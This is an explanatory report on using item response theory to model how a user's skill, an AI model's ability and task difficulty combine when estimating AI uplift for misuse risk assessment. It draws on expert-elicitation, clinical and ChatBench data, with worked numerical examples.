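# Joint models of AI ability and human attacker skill for estimating uplift

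## Uplift, ability and task difficulty

Uplift is the change in a person's performance on a task that comes from access to an AI model, relative to a stated baseline such as internet access alone. Governments and AI developers care about it mostly because of misuse. They want to know whether a model would make someone more likely to succeed at a cyberattack or at dangerous laboratory work. The answer plausibly depends on the person's existing skill, the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale and predicts the chance of success from both. A joint response model extends IRT so that the chance of success depends on the user's skill and the AI model's ability together. Nobody appears to have published such a model fitted to data on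 misuse, though most of the components for one exist.

A risk analyst usually starts with the share of problems a new model solves on a cyber security benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), and has to estimate how much likelier a particular attacker is to succeed with the model's help. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, put almost exactly this question to cyber security experts. They described a cybercrime group trying to develop and deploy malware against a large company, and told the experts that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI. Then they named a problem from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, and asked for the group's chance of success if that problem were the hardest one its AI model could solve. The experts put the chance at 30-35% for the language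 models of late 2024, and at 40-65% for a model that could solve the hardest problems in the set. Only seven experts answered every question, their estimates diverged widely, and Murray and colleagues discarded two people's answers because they had misread a question.

That exercise did not vary the attacker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) provides a question template with a slot for the threat actor and an instruction to allow for the human time spent fixing the model's mistakes. The same benchmark result can therefore lead to different answers for an amateur and a professional team. But the estimator still has to decide, case by case, how much the actor's skill matters. An IRT model would replace that decision with a rule that could be tested against data.

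### The Rasch model and log odds

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each person one number for skill, h, and each task one number for difficulty, b. Then

log odds of success = h − b

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and here they equal the person's skill, h, minus the task's difficulty, b. When skill equals difficulty, the log odds are zero and the person succeeds half the time. The chance of success is 73% when skill is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, 95% at three units above, and about 5% at three units below. The formula for converting log odds back to a chance is 1/(1 + e^−(h − b)).

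The models use log odds because percentages are limited to between 0 and 100, so a 95% chance can't rise by ten points. Log odds have no such limits, so the models can simply add and subtract skill and difficulty. However, the effect of a one-unit increase in log odds on the percentage depends on the starting point. Moving from 0 to 1 adds about 23 percentage points, while moving from 3 to 4 adds about 3.

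Because the model subtracts difficulty from skill, difficulty cancels when two people are compared on the same task, and the ratio of their odds of success is the same on every task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI, treats this as the property that lets an evaluator compare test-takers who sat different sets of items. The property holds only if the model fits. If one person is better than another at coding but worse at laboratory work, the ratio changes between tasks, and one skill number per person cannot describe how they compare.

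The two-parameter model relaxes the Rasch model by giving each task a discrimination, k, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with skill:

log odds of success = k × (h − b)

Someone whose skill is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if the task has k = 0.5 and 88% of the time if it has k = 2. The value of k also affects uplift. Suppose AI help is worth 1.5 units of skill. For a user whose skill matches the difficulty, it raises the chance of success from 50% to 68% when k = 0.5 and to 95% when k = 2. An analyst who measures uplift on one task and applies the result to another is therefore assuming that the two tasks discriminate equally well.

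### Estimating what nobody can observe

Skill and difficulty are latent, meaning they have to be inferred from results. The results form a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a pass or a failure. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) sets out the standard method, maximum likelihood, which looks for the skills and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. A computer starts with every skill and difficulty at zero and calculates the chance of a pass in each cell. If a test-taker passed 12 tasks but the predicted chances add up to 9, it raises that test-taker's skill. If fewer test-takers passed a task than predicted, it raises the task's difficulty. It repeats these steps until the predicted totals match the observed ones.

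The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every skill and every difficulty changes no prediction. The analyst has to fix the origin by convention, often by setting the average skill to zero, in which case a skill of zero means average for the people in the table rather than no skill. Maximum likelihood also gives no finite skill estimate for people who fail every task, because the fit keeps improving as the estimate falls. Novices facing hard tasks without AI are likely to fail every task.

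AI evaluation now uses the same methods, with models as the test-takers. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the table has the same form whether its rows are students or language models. It also reports that a well-chosen 1% to 18% of a benchmark's questions can be enough to recover a model's accuracy on the benchmark to within 2%. Models are better subjects than people in one respect, because they don't remember earlier attempts at a question. An evaluator can therefore ask a model the same question a hundred times and count how often it succeeds.

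*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability narrowly, as performance within one benchmark and one testing procedure. It also warns that data from tens or hundreds of models give much less precise estimates of item difficulty than the large samples used in human testing. Models also differ in which items they do better on. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for this to the Rasch model by placing models and items in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the log odds of a correct answer. Items can also be faulty. Truong and colleagues describe a well-known mathematics benchmark in which about 8.8% of the questions had errors, and removing those questions moved one model from ninth place to second. So even before accounting for a human user, inferring a model's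 ability at malware development from its score on hacking exercises requires a further assumption.

### Three measures of uplift

Write p₀ for a person's chance of success without the AI and p₁ for the chance with it. There are three common ways to state the gain:

- the difference in percentage points, p₁ − p₀
- the ratio of success rates, p₁/p₀
- the shift in log odds, which is the log odds of p₁ minus the log odds of p₀

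All three give the same result on whether the AI helps, but different results on whom it helps most. The table below shows an example calculation with invented users. The task has difficulty b = 0, and access to the AI adds 1.5 to everyone's log odds.

| User | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (h = −3) | 4.7% | 18.2% | 13.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
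| Skilled user (h = 0) | 50% | 81.8% | 31.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Expert (h = 2) | 88.1% | 97.1% | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Which user gains most from the AI depends on how uplift is measured. The novice gains most by the ratio of success rates, the skilled user gains most in percentage points, and all users gain equally in log odds. If uplift is measured by the relative drop in failures, the expert gains most, because the AI cuts the expert's failure rate to about a quarter of its original level and the novice's only from 95% to 82%.

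This is an old problem in medical statistics. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses trials of blood-pressure drugs against stroke in which treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 for patients at both moderate and mild risk. The absolute risk fell by 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group and by 0.6 points in the mild-risk group. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Skill and AI access presumably both affect success, so a claim that "novices gain more" is incomplete without a stated measure.

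The skilled user's lead in percentage points also depends on the task. If the difficulty rises from 0 to 3 and everything else stays the same, AI help raises the novice's success rate from 0.2% to 1.1%, the skilled user's from 4.7% to 18.2%, and the expert's from 27% to 62%, so the expert now gains the most. The gain in points depends on how close a person already is to being able to do the task. For a shift of 1.5, it peaks at 36 points for someone who would succeed about a third of the time unaided.

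Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift. They argue that it is easy to read and, because it has no units, can be compared across tasks scored in different ways. When the unaided success rate is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they propose treating this as a flag for a new capability. But the ratio's maximum depends on the user's unaided success rate. Someone who succeeds half the time unaided can never show a ratio above 2. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that should worry a safety researcher, but no user with an unaided success rate above 20% could reach it, however good the model. An infinite ratio can also arise by chance. If ten novices each have a 5% chance of succeeding unaided, all ten will fail in about 60% of trials, and any success with the model would then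 be wrongly flagged as a new capability.

It is easy to mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that non-experts writing laboratory protocols for a virology task had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol with frontier models as with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), a shift of about 1.55 in log odds. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that this made success "almost five times more likely", which describes a ratio of success rates. The two ratios are close only when success is rare. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises an unaided success rate of 5% to 20%, which is four times as high, but raises an unaided rate of 20% to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

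Log odds also have a defect, which appears when a trial mixes people of different skill. Colnet and colleagues call a measure "collapsible" if its value in a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The percentage-point difference is collapsible, but the shift in log odds is not. In a group with equal numbers of the three invented users from the table, the average success rate rises from 47.6% to 65.7%. This gain of 18.1 points equals the average of the three individual gains, but the shift in log odds is 0.75, half of the 1.5 that each user received. A trial that pools its participants can therefore understate the shift for each person, by an amount that depends on how varied the group was.

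The percentage-point gain is probably the right final measure for a decision about risk, because multiplying it by the number of people who would try gives the expected number of extra successes. In the first example, a thousand novices would account for 135 extra successes and ten skilled users for about three. Log odds are the natural scale for fitting a model and applying its results to other users and tasks, because the Rasch model adds and subtracts on that scale.

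### One test-taker per answer

The models above assume that a single test-taker produces each answer, so they don't fit a person working with an AI. If the analyst records a pass under the person, the estimate of that person's skill includes the AI's help and goes out of date with the next release. Recording it under the AI makes the predicted chance of success the same for a schoolchild and a professional. Giving each pair of person and AI its own ability might fit the data very well, but 50 people and 10 AI models would then require 500 ability estimates, none of which would help predict how an untested pair would perform. Analysts nearly always need to make that prediction, for a new AI model and an attacker who never took part in a trial.

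Pairings can also violate local independence, the assumption in ordinary IRT that one answer carries no information about another once skill and difficulty are known. Two novices who consult the same model on the same task may well receive the same wrong advice and both fail. Counting their failures as independent evidence will make the fit look more certain than it should.

Proposals for forecasting uplift from benchmarks tend to leave the person out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts the uplift ratio of a new model from its scores on several benchmarks, and its equation has no term for who the user is. IRT does have a precedent for more than two influences on a result. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes in the setting of AI systems that grade answers, adds terms for things such as the severity of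 the rater. By analogy one could add a term u for access to an AI:

log odds of success = h − b + u

The table of invented users uses this equation with u = 1.5. The equation assumes that everyone gains the same amount in log odds on every task, and its value of u applies to only one AI model. Predicting uplift from a new model requires making u a function of that model's ability, a. It may also need to depend on the user's skill, because a model's help might add to what a person can do or substitute for it.

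## How a user's skill and a model's ability can combine

The access term u can depend on the model's ability and the user's skill in several ways, each of which assumes something different about the work. Most of the formulas come from research on exam questions that require several skills, or on students who solve problems in pairs. Here they are adapted to a person and an AI, and the users in the worked examples are invented.

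### The additive rule

The simplest candidate adds the model's ability to the user's skill:

log odds without AI = h − b

log odds with AI = h − b + g + λa

Here g is a fixed gain from having access at all, and λ is the return to model ability, the log odds added by each unit of ability. Suppose g = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. A model with a = 2 adds 1.5 to everyone's log odds, and a model with a = 3 adds 2. The novice from the earlier table (h = −3, b = 0), who succeeds 4.7% of the time unaided, reaches 18% with the weaker model and 27% with the stronger one. g means little by itself because the zero of the ability scale is a convention. If the analyst sets the zero at the average model, g is the gain from an average model.

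The additive rule assumes that user skill and model ability trade off at a fixed rate. With λ = 0.5, two units of model ability always make up for one unit of user skill, so a good enough AI model can make up for any lack of skill. Psychometricians call a statistical model with this property compensatory. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) describes a compensatory model as one that multiplies each of a person's skills by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a chance of success. The additive rule treats the AI's ability as one more skill in that sum.

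*A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2019) is a precedent for splitting the sum between two parties. It models the log odds of a person's response, when paired with a partner, as the sum of a trait of the person responding, a trait of the partner and a term for that particular pairing, minus the difficulty of the item. Gin and colleagues fitted the model to speed-dating data and found attraction between particular pairs that the two people's individual traits didn't account for. Setting the pairing term to zero and the partner's trait to g + λa gives the additive rule. But they estimate the partner's trait from how people respond when paired with that partner, whereas a comes from tests the AI took alone, and an AI could score well on those tests and still explain things badly to a novice.

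Under the additive rule everyone gains equally in log odds, though not in percentage points.

### Letting the gain vary with skill

A skill-by-access interaction, γh, lets the gain in log odds differ between less and more skilled users:

log odds with AI = h − b + g + λa + γh

The shift from AI access is now g + λa + γh. If γ is negative, novices gain more in log odds, and if it is positive, experts do. At γ = −1 the user's skill cancels out, and everyone with the AI has the same chance of success. If g + λa = 1.5 and γ = −0.3, a novice with h = −3 gets a shift of 2.4, which raises their success rate from 4.7% to 35%, while an expert with h = 2 gets a shift of 0.9 and goes from 88% to 95%. With γ = +0.3, the novice reaches only 8% and the expert 98%.

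The straight line can't hold at every skill level, because with γ = −0.3 the formula implies that the AI harms anyone whose skill is above 5. The formula also uses the same γ for every AI, though a stronger model might narrow the gap between users more than a weak one. An analyst could allow for that by replacing γh with γha.

This interaction is narrower than the pairing term in Gin and colleagues' model. Their term can take any value for any pair, so it can't be used to predict the result for an untested pair, while γh requires only the user's skill. Jie (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate*, cites a finding that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from AI support in skin cancer recognition, which fits a negative γ. However, a larger gain in accuracy for beginners doesn't by itself show that γ is negative, since beginners also had more room to improve.

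### When either partner suffices

Suppose that the person and the AI each attempt the whole task and one success is enough. The pair then fails only if both fail:

chance with AI = 1 − (1 − p_user)(1 − p_AI)

An AI that succeeds 80% of the time raises a novice's success rate from 5% to 81% and an expert's from 90% to 98%. The novice gains 76 points and the expert 8, though the AI removes four-fifths of the failures in both cases. In log odds, the gains are 4.4 and 1.7. An analyst who fitted the interaction formula to such data would therefore find a negative γ, even though the novice was no better than the expert at using the AI.

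Halpin (2016), in *Assessing Outcomes and Processes of Student Collaboration*, traces the formula to a 1955 model by Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon of groups working on "eureka" problems, where everyone can see that an answer is right once someone proposes it. Their formula gave every member the same chance of success, whereas Halpin lets that chance depend on the member's ability and on the problem, as in IRT. In his experiment, online workers took a twelfth-grade mathematics test alone and then a second one in pairs, talking by online chat. He compared the results of 45 pairs with several rules. Thirteen pairs matched the either-suffices rule, and 16 performed like their better member working alone. Another 6 performed like their weaker member, 6 did no better than two people working separately who both had to be right, and 4 matched none of the rules. All the partners were human, the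 sample used to calibrate the problems was small, and Halpin questioned how distinct the rules are.

The rule assumes that the two partners' failures are independent once the difficulty of the task is known. If the AI tends to fail on the problems that defeat the user, the chance that both fail is higher. The formula that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use for this is

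chance that both fail = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures. For the expert who fails 10% of the time and the AI that fails 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 cuts the pair's success rate from 98% to 94%. If the AI fails on every problem that the expert fails on, the expert gains nothing. The novice loses almost nothing from shared failures, because the AI alone succeeds 80% of the time and the novice added only one point to that. So the independence assumption matters a lot for estimates of expert uplift and very little for novices with a strong model.

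The rule also implies that a person with an AI never does worse than the AI alone, but in practice people often do. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations beat the better of the two partners in only 30% of cases. They also derive a limit on the correlation between the partners' errors, above which no method of choosing between their answers by confidence can beat the better partner. The limit is an approximation for partners who do little better than guessing. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it comes to 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The limit also doesn't cover conversations in which the partners arrive at an answer that neither had at the start.

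Most of that evidence comes from judgements such as diagnoses, where the answer itself doesn't show whether it is right. The either-suffices rule is more plausible for tasks where success is obvious, such as writing software that either runs or doesn't.

### When the task needs both

Some tasks have separate components, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. For a task that needs knowledge and manual skill,

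chance of success = p_knowledge × p_manual

A novice with a 0.1 chance of having the necessary knowledge and a 0.2 chance of managing the manual work succeeds 2% of the time. An AI that raises the chance of having the knowledge to 0.8 raises the success rate to 16%. Even perfect knowledge would raise this novice's success rate only to 20%. With the same AI, a technician from another field who has the same 0.1 chance for knowledge but a 0.9 chance for manual work goes from 9% to 72%. The AI multiplies both success rates by eight, but the technician gains 63 percentage points and the novice gains 14. People who lack only what the AI can supply gain the most percentage points.

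Psychometricians call this a non-compensatory model. J. B. Sympson introduced it in 1978 and Susan Whitely in 1980. Each component has its own difficulty and its own curve relating skill to the chance of success, and the model multiplies these chances. Tamano and colleagues give the example of x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which a student can solve only by knowing both fractions and algebra. A simpler family of models treats each skill as something a person either has or lacks. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* describes an "or-gate" version, in which one skill is enough, and an "and-gate" version, which requires all of them. These correspond to the either-suffices and both-needed rules, with allowances for lucky guesses and slips.

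The rules can also apply together. User and AI might each be able to supply the knowledge, so that either suffices for that component, while only the user can do the manual work:

chance with AI = [1 − (1 − p_knowledge)(1 − p_AI)] × p_manual

With an AI that supplies the right knowledge 78% of the time, the novice's success rate is about 16%, as before. The success rate of an expert with 0.9 on both components rises from 81% to 88%. The novice's 20% ceiling holds only if the AI's advice leaves manual skill unchanged. A model that could coach someone's technique from photographs of their work would raise that ceiling.

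### Recognising wrong advice

Halpin and Bergner (2018), in *Psychometric Models of Small Group Collaborations*, propose a model of pairs that builds on social combination theory, which predicts a group's results from what its members could do alone. The formula, as it appears in *cIRF functions*, the code that accompanies the model, is

chance for the pair = W(p₁ + p₂) + (1 − 2W)p₁p₂

Under this formula, the pair succeeds if both members could have solved the problem alone, fails if neither could, and succeeds with chance W if exactly one could. W therefore measures how reliably the pair chooses a right answer over a wrong one. At W = 1 the formula becomes the either-suffices rule, and at W = ½ it gives the average of the two members' chances. At W = 0 it gives the product of their chances, which here is the chance that both could solve the same problem rather than the chance that two components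 both succeed. A novice at 5% with an AI at 80% would then succeed 4% of the time, which is worse than having no AI.

Halpin's earlier work also considers a separate weight for each member. For a person with an AI, let v be the chance that a user who would have failed takes up correct advice, and let w be the chance that a user who would have succeeded holds out against wrong advice. Then

chance with AI = p_user × p_AI + w × p_user(1 − p_AI) + v × (1 − p_user)p_AI

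Someone who always follows the AI has v = 1 and w = 0, and so succeeds as often as the AI does. This greatly raises a novice's success rate but lowers the rate of anyone better than the AI.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, provide data from which v and w can be calculated. They define synergy as a final decision that is more accurate, on average, than both the unaided person and the AI alone. They sort cases with three digits, which record whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The pattern 101, for example, is a case in which a person who was right overruled an AI that was wrong. Synergy exists if and only if both of these hold:

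P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The right-hand side covers cases where the person and the AI agreed and the person then decided otherwise. If that never happens, the right-hand side is zero, and the conditions require people to be right more often than wrong both when they keep their own judgement against the AI and when they switch to the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues call the first requirement Human Correction and the second Algorithmic Correction.

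Both inequalities follow from subtraction. The first holds when final decisions are more accurate than the AI, and the second when they are more accurate than the unaided person. They can be used to identify the source of a gain in existing data, but not to forecast one. Uplift requires only the second inequality, so an AI can provide uplift without synergy. In all seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues examined, accuracy rose with the AI, but it exceeded the AI's own accuracy in only three. The other four showed uplift without synergy.

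The table uses their published counts. The last three columns are new calculations from those counts.

| Task | Unaided | AI alone | With AI | At least one right | Took up correct advice (v) | Held out against wrong advice (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 41% | 86% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 81% | 90% |
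| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 77% | 64% |

If one partner being right had been enough, accuracy with the AI would have matched the "at least one right" column. It fell short by 7 to 17 points, so the either-suffices rule would have overstated the uplift in every case. In the four tasks that showed no synergy (knee MRI, ECG, and endoscopy for bleeding and inflammation), clinicians whose first judgement was right kept it at least 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those who had been wrong mostly kept their own answer when the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues attribute these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but judging by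 these counts, the problem seems closer to the opposite, with clinicians too rarely accepting the AI's corrections. They had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) finds similar underuse among ordinary users. In the paper's model, a worker chooses between two answers by adding their own evidence to the AI's, which is weighted by the worker's trust in the AI. The two sets of evidence may overlap, and a worker who ignores this counts the shared evidence twice. The paper applies the model to ChatBench, a data set in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with one of two AI models. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, though people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o,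 the stronger of the two AI models, would have been more accurate alone than with its users.

In the same model, a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate if the worker trusts the AI fully, ignores the overlap, and already holds more than half of the AI's evidence. The effect looks small in an example worked from the formula, where a worker who is right 84% of the time falls to 83% when an AI that is right 69% of the time only repeats evidence the worker already had. Of the rules above, only the one with v and w allows such a loss without a negative shift in log odds. However, choosing between two answers is unlike most misuse tasks, because a guess is right half the time.

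A novice has less reason than a clinician to reject good advice and is less able to spot bad advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting inferior advice without the judgement to see that the AI is wrong, and cites work in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Skill may therefore raise w and lower v. Reliance also depends on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on the AI within a few rounds. People who never find out that the advice was wrong can't adjust in this way.

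Longer tasks give users more chances to catch mistakes. Suppose a user follows the AI's plan, which is sound throughout with chance q, and notices and repairs a flawed plan with chance r. Then

chance with AI = q + (1 − q)r

Suppose a novice succeeds 1% of the time unaided and can repair 2% of flawed plans, while a skilled user succeeds 20% of the time unaided and can repair 60%. If the AI's plan is sound only 2% of the time, the novice's success rate rises from 1% to 4% and the skilled user's from 20% to 61%. The skilled user gains more in both percentage points and log odds (1.8 against 1.4). If the plan is sound half the time, the novice reaches 51% and the skilled user 80%, but the novice gains more in log odds (4.6 against 2.8). At 90%, the novice gains more in percentage points as well. The sign of γ can therefore change as models improve, and a trial's finding that experts gain more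 may not hold for the next model. The example keeps the repair rate r fixed, which overstates the skilled user's gain if better models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### Patterns that would tell the rules apart

The rules differ most for novices. In the table below, each rule has parameters that raise a user's chance of success from 50% to 82%, so they all give the same result in the middle row.

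| Success rate without AI | Additive | γ = −0.3 | γ = +0.3 | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 18% | 35% | 8% | 65% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 88% | 97% | 95% | 98% | 96% |

Researchers would need a very large trial to distinguish 95% from 98%, but only a modest one to distinguish 8% from 65%. A trial that recruited only experts would provide almost no evidence about which rule holds.

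The both-needed rule has no column because its prediction depends on more than the unaided success rate. For example, a novice with 0.24 for knowledge and 0.2 for manual skill and another with 0.053 and 0.9 both succeed about 5% of the time unaided. If the AI raises knowledge to 0.9 for each, the first reaches 18% and the second 81%. The additive rule gives both novices the same h and predicts 18% for both, so someone who tested only the first could easily take the result as support for that rule.

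Overall fit is a poor guide to which model is right. Tamano and colleagues review simulations in which researchers generated test results with a non-compensatory model and then fitted a compensatory (additive) one. The average errors were small, but the errors were large for people strong in one skill and weak in another. These people fail problems that the additive model predicts they will probably pass, so the fit underestimates their skills, especially the stronger one. A novice with a capable AI has the same uneven profile, so an additive model fitted mostly to well-matched pairs would probably overstate the novice's chances on a task that needs manual skill. The usual error bars would not reveal this problem, because in Tamano and colleagues' simulations they hardly differed from error bars that allowed for the wrong choice of model. Non-compensatory models are also harder to fit. Tamano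 and Mochihashi (2026), in *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, give this as a main reason why researchers seldom use them, even for tests they suit.

Each rule nevertheless implies a pattern that a suitable trial could look for:

| Rule | Pattern that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Additive | AI access shifts log odds equally for novices and experts, and the shift grows in a straight line with model ability |
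| Additive with interaction | The shift rises or falls steadily with user skill, at the same rate for every model |
| Either suffices | AI access removes the same share of failures at every skill level, and that share equals the AI's success rate when it works alone |
| Both needed | Success levels off as models improve, and people with equal unaided success rates gain very different amounts |
| Recognising wrong advice | Some users do worse than the AI alone, and skilled users gain more from error-prone models than novices do |

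A negative γ and the either-suffices rule would both produce larger log-odds gains for novices. An AI-alone condition, which tests the model on the same tasks with no human contribution beyond a simple starting instruction, would help to separate them. It measures p_AI directly, so the either-suffices formula has no free parameters. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time alone and novices with it succeed 35% of the time, the either-suffices rule is wrong for that task, whatever the value of γ.

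## Skill at working with AI as a separate human trait

The additive rule, with or without an interaction term, assumes that two people with the same unaided skill gain equally from the same AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) drops that assumption. It uses a Bayesian IRT model to estimate two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with an AI. This model is the closest published precedent for a joint response model of uplift, although its tasks were harmless exam questions. Riedl and Weidmann mostly use "synergy" to mean that people do better with the AI than alone, which is uplift. Campagner and colleagues use the word only when people working with the AI also do better than the AI alone.

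### The ChatBench experiment

The data came from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, into conversations. Of these questions, 228 were in mathematics, 84 in physics and 84 about moral judgements. Online workers answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned $5 plus 10 cents per right answer and could write to the chatbot however they liked. About half had to commit to their own answer on each of the nine questions before consulting the AI, while the rest went straight to it. Chang and colleagues also put every question to each model 50 times with no person involved. Riedl and Weidmann's analysis covers 667 participants.

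Working alone, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the AI and to 5 among those who first answered on their own. Users caught some of Llama's mistakes, and they failed to get good answers out of GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of them. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one, often because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a number.

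In a conversation, the AI's success rate, p_AI, depends on the user as well as on the AI and the task. This complicates the rules that treat p_AI as independent of the user. Skill with an AI therefore has at least two parts, getting a right answer out of the model and recognising it. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data only needed to recognise right answers, because they received the AI's advice without having to ask for it.

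The same data also cast doubt on using a single difficulty, b, for each question. Across questions, the AI's accuracy on its own had a correlation of only about 0.26 with how much people improved by using it. The correlation is weak partly because few people answered each question, which makes the estimates noisy. But people may also gain less from AI on a problem that is awkward to restate in a chat than on an equally hard one that takes one line to type, and no rule with one b per task can represent that difference.

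### Two abilities per person

The equations below are reconstructed from published descriptions of Riedl and Weidmann's model, whose exact form may differ. Riedl and Weidmann write θ for solo ability (h in earlier sections) and κ for collaborative ability, which is how well a person solves tasks with an AI.

log odds alone = θ − b

log odds with AI = κ + m − b

Here m is the average gain from the AI model in use, with separate values for GPT-4o and Llama. Both abilities average zero across people. Subtracting the first line from the second gives a person's uplift in log odds, m + κ − θ, so two people with the same θ can now gain different amounts.

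It helps to split κ into a part that solo ability predicts and a remainder, δ:

κ = (1 + γ)θ + δ

The uplift is then m + γθ + δ. This is the additive rule with a skill-by-access interaction, γ, and a personal term, δ, for how much better or worse someone works with an AI than their solo skill would predict. The earlier rules set δ to zero for everyone.

Because the model is Bayesian, it starts from an assumed distribution of ability across people and updates it with each person's answers. Someone who fails all three solo questions therefore gets a low but finite estimate of θ, whereas maximum likelihood would give no finite estimate. Estimates for individuals are still rough, because by the usual formula three questions of middling difficulty give a standard error of about 1.2 log odds for a person's θ.

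Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, after adjusting for question difficulty and user ability. Kong and colleagues pooled both models from the same experiment and estimated a gain of 21 points, so the estimated gain depends somewhat on the method.

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether the model needs two abilities for each person by comparing how well its competing versions predict answers. They used expected log predictive density, which adds up, across all answers, the logarithm of the probability that a model fitted to other data would give to what the person actually did. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the two-ability version scored higher by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2, a difference of about five standard errors that is very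 unlikely to be chance.

The difference per answer is small, though. Each of the 667 people gave 12 or more answers, so the better model gave the actual answer a probability less than 1% higher on average. One short answer depends a lot on luck, so a trait that barely improves predictions of single answers can still matter over a long task.

The comparison also doesn't establish what kind of difference exists between κ and θ. One ability would be enough only if κ equalled θ for everyone, which requires γ and every person's δ to be zero. Depending on how the one-ability version was specified, a negative γ could have produced part of the 50.9 even if nobody had a separate talent for working with AI. Evidence for δ has to come from something that predicts results with AI but not without it.

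### How weaker users can gain most and still finish behind

Riedl and Weidmann report in their summary that high-ability users perform best overall and that lower-ability users receive the largest boost. The two claims are compatible, and they don't determine the sign of γ. If the average participant gets 55% of questions right alone, a gain of 29 percentage points is a shift of about 1.46 in log odds. The table applies that shift to two invented users, one unit below and one unit above average in solo ability, with δ = 0.

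| User | Alone | With AI, γ = −0.3 | With AI, γ = 0 | With AI, γ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (θ = −1) | 31% | 72% | 66% | 64% |
| Stronger (θ = 1) | 77% | 91% | 93% | 94% |

In every column, the stronger user finishes ahead but the weaker user gains more percentage points, even when γ is positive and the stronger user gains more in log odds. An analyst who took "the largest boost" as evidence of a negative γ, and applied that γ to novices attempting tasks they almost never complete, could considerably overstate the novices' uplift.

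Chance also exaggerates the pattern in raw scores. Among people who would get 55% of questions right in the long run, about 9% will miss all three solo questions by chance. They look weak, and when they score closer to their average in the second phase, the AI seems to have helped them a lot. Fitting both abilities at once reduces this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the IRT model to comparing scores before and after.

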